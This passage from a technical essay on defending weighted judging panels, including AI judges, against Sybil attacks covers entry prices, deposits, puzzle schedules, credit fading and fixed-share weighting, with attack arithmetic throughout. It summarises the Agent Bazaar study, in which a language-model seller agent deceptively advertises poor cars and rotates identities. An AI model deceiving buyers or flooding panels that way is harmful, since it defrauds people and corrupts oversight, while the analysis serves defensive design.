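An attacker can also flood the panel just to keep rivals out. If a party registers a million identities right after the 20 founders, it gains less than 5% of the credit, but the next honest judge starts 27.6 nats behind instead of 6.1. At 0.1 nats per question, that judge needs 276 questions to catch up instead of 61. This is consistent with Resnick and Sami's lower bound, which concerns the worst case. Shrinking endowments protect the founders from any number of Sybils, but they also make honest judges who arrive after a flood take longer to catch up, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the flood's size.

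Whether 276 questions is too many depends on how quickly the panel gets through cases. An AI judge that reviews a thousand code changes a day could answer them in less than a third of a day, provided the test results came back as quickly. A human specialist who sees two cases a week would need more than two and a half years. The delay also hurts the panel when the newcomer is much better than the existing judges, because the panel keeps making errors that the newcomer could have prevented.

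### What happened when Maze gave every account points

Maze, a file-sharing network developed at Peking University, gave every new account the same 4,096 points. Users earned points by uploading files and spent them by downloading, and those with more points got faster service. Lian, Peng and colleagues explain in *Robust Incentives via Multi-level Tit-for-tat* that newcomers needed points because they had to download something before they had anything to share. Maze had more than 1.4 million registered users by the time of that paper.

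Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, examined a log from February and March 2005 covering more than 161,000 users, 32 million transfers and 437 terabytes. Some users had created extra accounts and spent those accounts' starting points on downloads from their main account, which earned points for the uploads. They then discarded the extra accounts, most of which were active for only a day or two and generally downloaded from nobody else.

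Maze's prices made the trick more profitable. An upload earned 1.5 points per megabyte, while a download cost 1 point per megabyte at first and as little as 0.1 for the later parts of a large file. Downloading a 3,000-megabyte file therefore cost 690 points but earned the uploader 4,500. A new account started with 4,096 points, so it could download five such files from the main account before its balance fell so low that Maze limited its speed. The main account would earn 22,500 points. One user uploaded the same three-gigabyte DVD image 29 times.

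Maze's users had voted to let uploads earn more points than downloads used up, so two established users could both gain by sending each other large files, without any new accounts. If each uploaded 10 gigabytes to the other, both gained at least 5,000 points. The study found 73 pairs of users who uploaded more to each other than to everyone else combined. A market in which one trader's gain is another's loss would have prevented this collusion, but the extra accounts could still have passed on their starting credit.

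Many users also restarted under new names, which is known as whitewashing. Yang and Zhang found in *An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* that the point system generally worked but encouraged the more selfish users to whitewash their accounts. Lian, Zhang and colleagues suggest that some users preferred to feed points to a main account instead of restarting, to keep its high score or its list of friends.

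The 2007 study can't show how common cheating was, because it had no way to determine users' intentions or tell reliably whether two accounts belonged to one person. Instead, the study examined the heaviest uploaders for suspicious patterns. One of the suspects was the network's top uploader, who was probably innocent.

They also tested whether EigenTrust would have done better than points, using ten well-known users as the pre-trusted peers. Several of the 14 suspected colluders still scored well. One had sent almost all of his 29.7 gigabytes of uploads to accomplices, but a pre-trusted user happened to download 734 kilobytes from him. That transfer raised his score about eightfold and moved him from 1,905th place to 334th. An honest user who mainly served other people at his university scored poorly, because the university as a whole downloaded far more than it uploaded.

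Maze had reason to give newcomers generous endowments, because a file-sharer who can't download has nothing to offer. A judge whose vote counts for almost nothing can still give verdicts, which the system can compare with the answers. A panel can therefore make its endowments very small and still let newcomers prove themselves, as long as they are willing to do the early work for little influence.

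## Setting the price of entry

Small endowments weaken each new identity, and an entry price limits how many identities a party can afford. Suppose an attack takes m identities at a price of K each, and the verdict is worth V to the attacker. The attack loses money if

m × K > V.

In the earlier example, 61 newcomers could reverse the verdict of a panel split 80 to 20. If that verdict is worth $10,000, the price of entry has to exceed $164 per newcomer. Eleven newcomers could reverse a 55 to 45 split, so protecting a $10,000 verdict that close requires a price of about $910.

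The price also depends on the endowment. Reversing a margin of M points takes more than M/w newcomers of weight w, so the attack loses money whenever

K/w > V/M.

This sets a price per point of starting weight, which is about $167 when the margin is 60 points and $10,000 is at stake. A newcomer who starts with one point should pay the full $167, while one who starts with 0.01 points need pay only $1.67. Honest newcomers with little money can therefore pay less by accepting less influence at first.

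Even a price of $1.67 per identity makes some attacks expensive. In the previous section, a party registered a million identities just to hold back honest newcomers. At this price, that would cost $1.67 million. A price also helps the designer estimate the largest possible flood, and Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter requires that estimate. For example, a party with $100,000 can buy about 60,000 identities.

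V has to include every verdict the identities will influence. If the same 61 identities reverse ten verdicts worth $10,000 each before anyone removes them, the price per identity has to exceed about $1,640. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) points out that an identity bought for K and kept for T periods costs only K/T per period. Any one-off price therefore becomes negligible if the attacker can keep the identity long enough.

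### Why newcomers pay even without a fee

A community can also make joining less attractive by treating newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) explains why this tends to happen wherever people can change their names freely. In its model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one does, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither does, both get nothing. Everyone can see the history of every name, and in each period newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

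When names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous period. But a cheater who can get a new name for free can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to cooperate with veterans, who often exploit them in return. Anyone who cheats and changes names is treated as a newcomer again, which removes the gain from cheating. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. To deter cheating, veterans must expect to do better than newcomers by more than the gain from cheating once. Letting veterans exploit newcomers is the least wasteful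 way to create that gap, because the veterans gain some of what the newcomers lose.

The dues reduce the average payoff per period from 1 to 1 − α/(2−α). If a tenth of the players leave each period, the average is about 0.95. Over an average stay of ten periods, each player loses about half a unit, mostly at the beginning.

Giving newcomers little weight on a panel also puts a burden on entry, but Friedman and Resnick note that such slow starts waste more than schemes that transfer something from newcomers to veterans. The panel loses information, and the veterans gain nothing from the newcomers' low weight.

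An entry fee can replace the dues. If the system shares the fees among existing players, the money isn't wasted, although people who leave early may not get their fee back. The bigger problem is that a fee deters rich people less than poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a dollar matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. Cheating once gains a player 1 unit, so the fee has to exceed 100 to deter the wealthy. But a poor player gains only about 10 from an average stay, so they wouldn't pay it. A panel that set its fee high enough to deter a large company would similarly exclude many independent experts.

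Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, looked for a way to avoid both entry fees and permanent distrust of newcomers. In their simulated file-sharing network, peers treated each stranger according to how earlier strangers had behaved, giving less help if those strangers had mostly taken files and given nothing back. The simulated users switched to strategies that seemed to benefit them more. Under this policy they had little reason to whitewash, or return under a new identity to escape a bad record, and whitewashing nearly disappeared without a fee or a central authority to hand out identities.

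However, an attacker can exploit this policy by misbehaving under throwaway names, just as with starting credit that adjusts to whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick also found little benefit in a related rule that waives the dues after any period in which nobody cheated. With 1,000 players who each slip up 1% of the time, only about one period in 23,000 has no slip-ups.

### How large a deposit should be

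A panel can hold a refundable deposit from newcomers, large enough to cover the harm they might do, instead of charging them a permanent fee. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) calculates limits on that harm. In each round, two of N users have a chance to interact, and each can gain or lose up to ρ. A protocol decides whether they should go ahead, based on results users reported earlier. The paper compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have earned if they had known one another from the start and dealt only among themselves.

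After T rounds, the shortfall is at most on the order of ρ(NT²)^(1/3). If k = T/N is the number of rounds per user, this bound equals N × ρk^(2/3), so each dishonest user adds on the order of ρk^(2/3) to the shortfall. For k = 1,000, that is 100ρ, up to a constant factor.

Christiano also proves that no protocol can guarantee to keep the harm below the order of ρk^(1/2), or about 32ρ for k = 1,000. When results are noisy, luck alone typically shifts a user's total over k interactions by about √k, so the community has to bear roughly that much harm before it can tell a bad user from an unlucky one.

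These limits apply to each identity, so a party with 1,000 identities might do 1,000 times the damage. Christiano acknowledges that they are too loose to discourage Sybil attacks. For systems that can handle payments, he suggests that a new user deposit at least ρ before each interaction with an established user and get it back if the interaction goes well.

A panel's operator mainly has to decide when a judge loses the deposit. If the operator always returns it, an attacker loses only the interest. At 5% a year, tying up $164 for a month costs 68 cents, so 61 identities cost about $42. The operator should hold the deposit until an outside check has settled the verdict. If such checks expose only one attack in four, and the attacker keeps the $10,000 either way, each deposit has to exceed $656 to make the attack unprofitable.

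An honest judge who is right 80% of the time and forfeits $164 for every wrong verdict loses an average of $33 per verdict. The weighted-score rule described earlier is more lenient, because a judge loses tokens only by scoring below the average. The panel shouldn't rule on deposits itself, because a party that captured the majority could then confiscate the honest judges' deposits. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees to deposits for a similar reason, since a fee doesn't require a central authority to judge anyone's conduct.

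### Comparing ways to charge

| Entry cost | Who bears it | Does it grow with the attack? | Effect of money or rented identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Every entrant, especially the poor and those who leave early | Yes, in proportion to the number of identities | Rich attackers can pay, and existing accounts may sell for less than the fee |
| Refundable deposit | Entrants, through lost interest and penalties for honest mistakes | Yes, if the operator detects attacks | Attackers can borrow the money |
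| Computational work | Every entrant, and existing members if they must repeat it | Yes, and faster than the number of identities in some designs | Fast or rented hardware cuts the cost |
| Waiting period | Honest newcomers, and the panel that needs them | Hardly, because identities can wait side by side | Attackers stockpile identities or buy old ones |
| Personhood credential | People who have to prove they are distinct | Yes, each identity needs another person | Attackers rent credentials from real people |
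| Agent identifier tied to an owner | Owners and the registry | Only if the panel charges or limits each owner | Attackers recruit owners or set up companies |

A waiting period still helps against whitewashing, since a judge who loses an identity can't return at once. But an attacker who wants a fresh identity every day can get around a 30-day wait by keeping 30 identities in the queue.

### When one payment covers several identities

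An identity may cost much less than the designer intended. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines requirements that several identities can share, such as a phone number that verifies more than one account. If a resource costs R and supports s identities, and each identity costs a further c, the cost per identity can fall from R + c to R/s + c.

Suppose a panel requires a phone number that costs $150, and opening an account costs another $14. The intended price is $164 per identity, so 61 should cost $10,004. But if each number can verify five accounts, the attacker needs only 13 numbers and pays $2,804 in total.

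Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues estimate that counting one phone number per account overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite an earlier study of Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts used numbers that supported five or more accounts. The lowest reported market price for a verified account was below the cost of verifying an account with its own number, so an attacker may do better to buy accounts than to create them.

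Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that hides its users' locations, raised its limit on relays per internet address from two to eight in 2023. Maleki and colleagues modelled an attacker who wants to control a quarter of the relays that help users find hidden websites. In their model, the higher limit reduced the cost of this attack by 8% to 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to that of a relay. A low limit on how many identities can share a resource prevents much of this saving without raising the price for someone who needs only one identity.

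### Raising the price during a flood

A fixed price treats a busy day and an attack alike. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, propose an algorithm called Ergo that raises the price as more identities arrive. It charges in resource burning, meaning work that uses up something measurable, such as computing time. Ergo works in three steps:

1. It estimates how often honest newcomers arrive.
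2. It gives each entrant a puzzle with difficulty 1, plus 1 for every identity that joined during the usual gap between honest arrivals.
3. Once arrivals and departures add up to one eleventh of the membership, every member has to solve an easy puzzle at the same time. Ergo removes those who fail.

Suppose one honest judge usually joins each day. An attacker who adds 61 identities in a day must do 1 + 2 + … + 61 = 1,891 units of work, while an honest judge who arrives just afterwards does 62. If the attacker adds 610 identities instead, the attacker's work rises about a hundredfold, to 186,355 units, but the honest judge's rises only about tenfold, to 611. In general, during a heavy attack, honest participants' work grows with the square root of the attacker's.

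Gupta and colleagues simulated attacks using a week of arrivals and departures from Bitcoin and models of three other networks. Under the heaviest attacks, honest participants spent up to 100 times less than under earlier defences. Adding a classifier to screen out Sybils raised this to as much as 1,000 times less. But the researchers took the classifier's 98% accuracy from another study, and an attacker using AI agents might be harder to recognise.

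A patient attacker can avoid the rising price of entry by adding one identity a day. Ergo's third step limits how many of these identities the attacker can keep by requiring all of them to solve a puzzle at the same time. If the attacker controls at most 1/18 of the computing power, Sybils always make up less than a sixth of the members.

That assumption is reasonable for a network with thousands of computers but not for a small panel. If 20 honest judges each use one machine, an attacker with two similar machines has 1/11 of the computing power. A panel could keep the rising schedule but charge money, which would make a sudden flood expensive without requiring honest judges to own as much hardware as the attacker.

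### Making identities expensive to keep

Computing power is also a poor measure of how many people are taking part, because some hardware is much faster than the rest. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki and colleagues estimate that one graphics processor can solve as many ordinary hash puzzles as 3,500 standard processor cores. A machine built for Bitcoin mining can match about 65 million cores. If 10,000 honest participants had one core each, an attacker with one graphics processor could hold 26% of the active identities, and an attacker with ten could hold 78%.

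One proposal instead uses a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps have to run one after another. Extra processors can't speed it up, but anyone can check the answer quickly. In each period, the system publishes a fresh random number, and every identity has to run the calculation on that number combined with its own key. All answers are due at the same time. An attacker can't do the work in advance, reuse it for another identity or spread it over the day.

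Maleki and colleagues estimate that the fastest standard processors are only two to eight times faster than honest participants' machines. If the attacker's cores are seven times faster, 100 of them could hold 6.5% of the active identities in the example above, and 1,000 could hold 41%. In their tests, each core kept only one identity active in each two-second period. When identities needed only a digital signature to show they were still present, one core kept nearly 80,000 active. Requiring idle identities to check in this way during a waiting period therefore adds almost no work for an attacker.

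If the honest calculation takes ten seconds every hour, an attacker spends less than a cent a month on each identity. The main obstacle is the number of processors needed at the same moment, about 143,000 for a million identities. That requirement could protect a large network, but an attacker who needs only 61 identities could run them on nine fast cores.

A recurring fee also makes the cost grow with the number of identities and the time the attacker keeps them. Maleki and colleagues point out that fees require a payment system, link identities to financial accounts, and don't limit how many identities a rich attacker can run at once. The first two drawbacks matter less on a panel that already pays its judges and could deduct the fee from their earnings.

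### One identity per person or owner

Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person only one trusted name. An intermediary issues at most one certificate per person in each community. People can still take part under other names, but everyone treats those names with suspicion. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation without excluding poor players.

The certificate need not reveal who its holder is. Friedman and Resnick describe a method called a blind signature, which works like a sealed envelope containing carbon paper and a letter with the applicant's new name. The intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. Only the applicant opens the envelope. The intermediary could still guess whose name it is from the timing if the applicant uses it immediately, so it is safer to wait for a random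 period.

Somebody has to make sure the applicants are different people. Ford and Strauss (2008) suggest holding "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each gets one online persona. An attacker then has to recruit people instead of running a script, but the designer no longer controls the price of an identity. If people rent out their credentials for $50 each, 61 of them cost $3,050, and reversing a $10,000 verdict is profitable again. Holders would probably charge more if misuse meant losing the only trusted name they could ever have in that community.

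For AI agents, the designer also has to decide whether to count agents or owners. On Moltbook, which has nearly ninety agents per person, a limit of one identity per agent would restrict hardly anyone. A limit per owner would prevent one person from casting ninety votes, but if companies count as owners, an extra identity costs no more than setting up another company. Charging each owner more for every additional agent would still allow legitimate fleets, but owners could likewise avoid the higher charges by setting up more companies.

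### When supporters share the cost

The calculations so far assume that one party pays for the whole attack, but several people may want the same verdict. Wagman and Conitzer give an example with two voters on each side, in which an extra vote costs 15% of what winning is worth to each voter. Under their best rule for voters who act alone, a tie gives each side a 50% chance. If both supporters of one option buy an extra vote, that option's chance rises to 80%. Each pays 15% of the value of winning and gains 30%, although neither would profit from buying a vote alone.

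This greatly changes the necessary price. Suppose 100 judges favour "safe" and 50 favour "unsafe". If cheats act alone and an extra vote costs a fraction c of what winning is worth, "safe" wins with probability 1/2 + 50c, so a cost of 1% is enough for the majority to win every time.

If supporters can share costs, 50c becomes c × (1/50 + 1/51 + … + 1/99), or about 0.70c, under the best rule. A cost of 1% then gives the majority only a 50.7% chance of winning. To make the majority certain to win, an extra vote has to cost about 72% of what the verdict is worth to each judge.

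V in the break-even rule should therefore be the combined gain of everyone who might contribute to the attack. If 100 firms would each gain $10,000 from the same verdict and can agree to split the cost, V is $1 million. The price of an identity in the 61-newcomer example then rises from $164 to about $16,400, which few honest judges would pay.

### A seller that keeps changing names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested what language models do when new identities are free. In its simulated market, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest agent controls several of the sellers and advertises poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each identity. Buyers see up to five listings at a time, with the sellers' reputations but not their names. A seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among its last ten. When an identity's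 reputation falls below 0.3, the dishonest agent replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8.

All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, while the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. When the dishonest agent controlled three of the 12 sellers, it took less than 5% of the revenue, whichever model the buyers used. When it controlled nine, it took between 10% and 17%, and the Sonnet and GPT buyers accepted more dishonest offers than the Gemini buyers.

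These shares are much smaller than the dishonest agent's share of the sellers, so the buyers avoided many bad offers. But they also bought less, with bids falling from about ten per round when there were three dishonest identities to six when there were nine. Some of this drop may be because only three honest sellers were left.

Karten and colleagues then told buyers to be more sceptical, comparing each price with the usual range for the advertised quality and considering the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. With Gemini buyers and six dishonest identities, this reduced the dishonest agent's share of revenue by about 30% without much effect on the amount of trade. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

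The team also trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a sceptical buyer. Training improved its detection of dishonest offers only slightly, from 88% to 92%. The trained model's rate of purchases from dishonest sellers was 11%.

The experiment didn't charge for new identities, but its prices show how large a fee would have to be. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer but sells for at least $27,500 when advertised as "good", so an agent that uses an identity for one such sale and then retires it has overcharged the buyer by at least $22,500. A fee that large would exceed the price of many of the "fair" cars that honest sellers offer, which start at $14,000.

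Lowering the starting reputation would burden honest sellers less. The dishonest identities' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 during the simulation, so replacing one with a new identity that started at 0.8 was a clear improvement. If newcomers started at 0.4, a seller with a reputation in that range would gain nothing by switching to a new identity.

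## Letting old credit fade

An identity can keep credit that no longer reflects how well it judges. Its owner may replace the model behind it with a cheaper one, or a model that judged last year's code well may judge this year's badly. The owner may also sell the identity. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, notes that a reputation becomes a tradeable asset once identities can be transferred.

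Fading deals with these problems by removing a little credit after each question, so judges have to keep giving correct verdicts to keep their weight. But it also shrinks veterans' lead over newcomers, which makes flooding easier. How much easier depends mostly on who gets the weight the veterans lose.

### Spending a good record on one false verdict

The credit farming described earlier is a form of on-off attack. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) uses this term for attacks that alternate between honest and malicious behaviour, which can be hard to detect promptly.

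*Applicability of Trust Management Algorithm in C2C services* (2023) simulated six kinds of fraud in consumer-to-consumer trade and used EigenTrust to score the traders. The fraudsters behaved normally for 50 transactions before cheating. Their scores eventually fell under the two simplest frauds, jumped and then stayed high under two more complex ones, and kept oscillating under the last two.

*ReDS* (2012) is more optimistic about networks where computers look up data for one another. It finds that on-off attackers do limited damage because they either miss chances to attack while they rebuild their scores or keep low scores and rarely get chosen. That is reassuring if each attack does only a little harm, but an attacker that needs to sway just one verdict never has to rebuild its score.

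When old credit fades, an attacker has to keep doing honest work to maintain a good record until a valuable verdict comes along. Fading doesn't stop an attacker who acts while the record is still fresh.

### How much of a veteran's lead survives

Suppose a judge earns one point per question and keeps 99% of existing credit each round. The judge's credit levels off at 100 points, because at that level the 1% loss equals the one point gained. After n questions, a newcomer who earns a point every time has

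100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

points. That comes to half the maximum after 69 questions and 90% after about 230. Without fading, a veteran of 10,000 questions leads a newcomer by 10,000 points, and the newcomer needs another 10,000 questions to reach half the veteran's credit, since the veteran keeps earning too.

The table applies different rates to a panel of 20 such veterans who split 16 to 4. A failed judge is one who stops earning points. The last column shows how many correct verdicts an attacker needs to reverse the split if a different identity gives each one just before the attack.

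| Credit kept each round | Maximum credit | Questions until a failed judge loses half | Correct verdicts the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 121 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 1,201 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 693 | About 12,000 |
| 100% | No limit | Never | About 120,000 |

Fading ten times more slowly makes the attack ten times more laborious, but it also leaves a failed judge in place ten times longer.

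The maximum rewards splitting in the same way as a cap on each identity's weight. At 99%, an attacker with 13 identities needs 256 correct verdicts from each, or 3,328 in total, because the early points fade while the later ones accumulate. An attacker with 1,201 identities needs only one correct verdict from each. Without fading, the total is about 120,000 however the attacker divides the work. A panel that fades credit therefore depends more on its price of entry.

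Larger penalties for wrong verdicts would remove failed judges sooner, and Prost argues that reputation should be easier to lose than to gain. But large penalties also hurt honest judges, who sometimes make mistakes. If each wrong verdict halves a judge's credit and credit doesn't otherwise fade, a judge who is right 90% of the time averages only 18 points in the long run. Prost also notes that a series of bad results is more informative than a single one, so it makes sense to save heavy penalties for repeated errors.

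### Fading the evidence instead of the score

When a reputation score is calculated from counts of good and bad outcomes, the counts can fade instead of the score. In Johnson's protocol, both counts shrink by about 1% for each round that an agent is inactive. A judge with 18 good outcomes and 2 bad ones has counts of 9 and 1 after 69 idle rounds, but still scores 0.90. One wrong verdict then lowers the score to 0.82, compared with 0.86 before the idle rounds.

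Johnson says this decay forces agents to keep participating if they want to keep high influence. However, an agent's voting weight depends on its score, which doesn't decay, so somebody who buys a dormant account with a score of 0.90 gets its full local reputation. Johnson's simulation used only this decay rate.

Prost recommends keeping both a score that favours recent results and a measure of confidence that grows with the evidence. With r good outcomes and s bad ones, uncertainty is 2/(r+s+2). A new judge and one with 49 good and 49 bad outcomes both have an expected score of 1/2, but the new judge's uncertainty is 1 and the other's is 0.02.

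*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that uses both numbers and where AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another. Evidence in Cairn has a half-life of three days, and the published rating moves towards a neutral 0.5 as confidence falls. An agent with counts of 18 and 2 starts with a rating of 0.84. This drops to 0.77 after three days without new evidence and 0.60 after nine.

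Chard and colleagues simulated agents that gave correct answers at first, then only wrong ones. Cairn caught 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest when the simulation ran longer. Once caught, these agents received little work until the evidence against them decayed. They then returned to use and had to be caught again, so they got the benefit of whitewashing just by waiting. On a panel, credit should therefore fade towards zero or a tiny endowment, so that a judge with a bad record gains nothing by staying idle.

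A panel should also keep checking the verdicts of low-credit judges, even when those verdicts barely count. When agents chose whom to use partly by rating, Cairn detected persistent liars with an F1 score of 0.94 (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). When they used only agents above a minimum rating, the score fell to 0.07, because nobody was producing new evidence about the agents below the minimum.

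How fast credit fades also has to suit how fast answers arrive. If it takes six months to discover that a code change was unsafe, a three-day half-life erases a judge's credit long before anyone can confirm it. Prost holds rewards in escrow until slow evidence comes in. This still depends on the evidence arriving, and in Prost's simulations the system could rarely settle whether criticism was justified.

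### The fixed-share rule

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied how to combine forecasters when different ones are best at different times. Their fixed-share rule updates the weights in two steps after each question. In the version for logarithmic loss, the first step is the Kelly market's own update, which shifts weight to the judges who gave the actual outcome a higher probability. The second step takes a small part α of everyone's weight and returns it equally. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write this step for n judges as

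new weight = (1 − α) × weight after the first step + α/n.

In a market, this would be a small wealth tax that pays everyone the same rebate.

Suppose judges A and B start with equal weight. For 1,000 questions, A gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.5. Then A's model changes, and A gives the actual outcome only 0.1. Without sharing, B needs 366 more questions to overtake A. With α = 1%, B's weight never falls below 0.5%, and B overtakes A after three questions.

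Herbster and Warmuth compare the panel with the best sequence of judges chosen in hindsight. If that sequence changes judge k times over T questions, the panel's extra loss is at most on the order of k log n + k log(T/k). The rule also worked well on real data in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), which used it to combine forecasts of hard drive failures. When α was at least one divided by the number of rounds, the combination beat the best single forecaster by 394 to 420 log units on quarterly forecasts and by 518 to 527 on yearly ones.

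All these forecasters were separate methods, but on an open panel the equal rebate rewards people for creating identities. If 900 of 1,000 identities belong to one party and α is 1%, that party receives 0.9% of all weight every round, however badly its identities have done.

If the Sybils guess, the first step takes most of this back. When honest judges give the actual outcomes 0.9 and the Sybils give them 0.5, the Sybils' share settles at about 2%. But Sybils can simply copy the panel's forecast, so that the first step leaves their share unchanged. From a standing start, their share after t rounds is then

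0.9 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ),

which passes one half after 81 rounds. They may not even have to answer. Mourtada and Maillard point out that under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who abstains keeps exactly the same weight.

With half the weight, the Sybils can reverse a verdict by betting all of it on the wrong answer, as in the flood of free tokens described earlier. They lose that weight, but the rebates start again in the same round, so the party can repeat the attack with the same identities 81 rounds later.

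*Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011) extends fixed share to panels that forecasters keep joining. The method divides the redistributed weight equally among everyone present, so each new identity an attacker registers would increase their share of the next redistribution.

### Returning weight according to endowments

The fix is to return the weight in proportion to bounded endowments. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, describe fixed share as returning weight to a "start vector", the panel's initial weights. They make these weights uniform, but *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) also considers unequal ones. Mourtada and Maillard's version for growing panels lets the designer choose each judge's entry weight and returns weight in those proportions.

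If the kth judge to enter gets an endowment proportional to 1/(k(k+1)), 900 Sybils that arrive after 100 honest judges hold 0.89% of all endowments. They therefore receive 0.0089% of the panel's weight each round instead of 0.9%. If they copy the panel forever, their share levels off at 0.89% instead of 90%. Even if they arrive right after 20 tested judges, their share can't exceed the 4.8% limit calculated earlier.

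This protection puts honest judges who join late at a disadvantage. The 1,000th entrant's guaranteed minimum weight is about a thousandth of what it would get under equal sharing. If this judge outscores the panel by 0.1 nats per question, it needs 69 more questions to make up the difference.

The designer can also return less weight each round. Under equal sharing, cutting α from 1% to 0.01% delays the copying flood from 81 rounds to 8,109. The guaranteed minimum weight falls by a factor of 100, but an accurate judge who gains 0.1 nats per question recovers that in about 46 questions. This trade-off is much better than the one in the earlier table, because good forecasts multiply a judge's weight instead of adding points to it. Mourtada and Maillard let α fall automatically, to 1/t at question t. When the best judge never changes, this also reduces the amount sharing can add to the panel's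 loss over 10,000 questions, from about 100 nats at a constant 1% to about 9.

Bousquet and Warmuth's main proposal restores judges' weight according to how much they held in the past. A specialist who did well on one type of question recovers quickly when that type comes back, and newcomers who never held much weight get little. But someone who bought a dormant account would also regain its old weight, so the method suits panels that can check who controls a key.

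### Letting unused endowments expire

Fading earned credit doesn't stop an attacker from stockpiling new identities and leaving them unused, because those identities haven't earned any credit. The endowment given to new identities therefore needs a separate expiry rule.

In the earlier market of 100 tokens, with one more released each day, a patient attacker could collect half the new total in 100 days. If unused endowments expire after 30 days and the tokens leave the market, the attacker can hold at most 30 of 130 tokens, or 23%. In general, the largest stockpile is the daily budget multiplied by the number of days before expiry.

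Fading addresses the threat of a veteran who sells an account or saves up a good record for one false verdict. Expiry doesn't help there, because the veteran earned that credit.

If the rule counts any verdict as use, a Sybil can keep its endowment by copying the panel once a month. It is safer to let the endowment expire unless the judge has improved on the panel's forecast on questions with known answers. The deadline should probably depend on how many suitable questions the judge has had a chance to answer, since a specialist might see only two a month. Expired credit should go back to the operator's reserve, because sharing it equally among the remaining identities would recreate the fixed-share problem.

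### MeritRank's three penalties

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) tested fading by age alongside two other penalties. MeritRank uses the feedback participants give one another to score them relative to a chosen starting point. In its main versions, a random walk starts there and moves between participants, favouring those who received more feedback, and participants it visits more often score higher. Only the relative size of each participant's outgoing feedback counts, so someone who praises ten Sybils divides their influence among them.

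Nasrulin and colleagues call a rule Sybil-tolerant if the attacker's gain stays bounded however many Sybils join. They measure the gain by dividing the total score of the extra identities by the score that the attacker's honest work earned. The penalties work as follows:

- The distance penalty, α, is the probability that the walk ends at each step. At α = 0.4, a long chain of Sybils behind the attacker's first identity gets at most 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …, or 1.5 visits for every visit to that identity.
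- The penalty for weak connection, β, applies when most of the walks that reach an identity pass through one particular participant. The rule then multiplies the identity's score by 1 − β. The designer chooses the threshold. Sybils often depend on a single link to the honest network, though an honest newcomer with one supporter may too.
- The age penalty, γ, multiplies the old score by 1 − γ each period, then adds the score from new feedback. A second version fades the feedback links instead.

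The simulation used nearly three years of activity on the forum of MakerDAO, an online organisation whose members vote on how to run it. The data covered 2,057 participants and 35,853 feedback links, divided into weeks. Each week, the walks started from the ten participants with the highest reputations. Nasrulin and colleagues randomly chose one of the top ten as the attacker. After 20 weeks, the attacker began adding Sybils every week, arranged in loops, chains and parallel branches.

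The distance penalty kept the attacker's gain bounded as the number of Sybils grew, and worked better with random walks than with maximum flow. The penalty for weak connection reduced the gain further and distorted the participants' scores less. (The paper says that β = 0 eliminates the gain entirely, but by its own formula β = 0 means no penalty.)

The age penalty, γ, made the attack more profitable. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.5, the attacker gained least when γ was zero and more as γ rose. Fading gave new feedback more weight than old, and the attacker could supply new Sybils every week, so the walks eventually visited the Sybils more often than honest participants.

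This test didn't cover the attacker the age penalty was meant to stop, who does some honest work once and relies on the credit for years. It also used simulated attacks by an already prominent member, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the mechanism is the same as in fixed share, where fading helps an attacker if new identities can collect the influence that veterans lose.

*Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022) repeats the warning about simple age-based fading. *Web3Recommend* (2023) uses MeritRank for decentralised recommendations, and *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023) uses it to reward peers who do work for others. The second paper attributes its system's Sybil tolerance to the distance penalty and to relative scoring from a chosen starting point. In that system, the scores of peers who stop contributing still fall relative to those of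 peers who keep working.

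## Counting copies of one model as one source

A panel can have near-identical judges even when nobody is attacking it, because honest judges that run the same model or rely on the same faulty report tend to err together. If fifty firms each register one judge and all run the same language model, their votes will be correlated, much like those of coordinated newcomers. Neither the price of entry nor an ownership check would prevent this.

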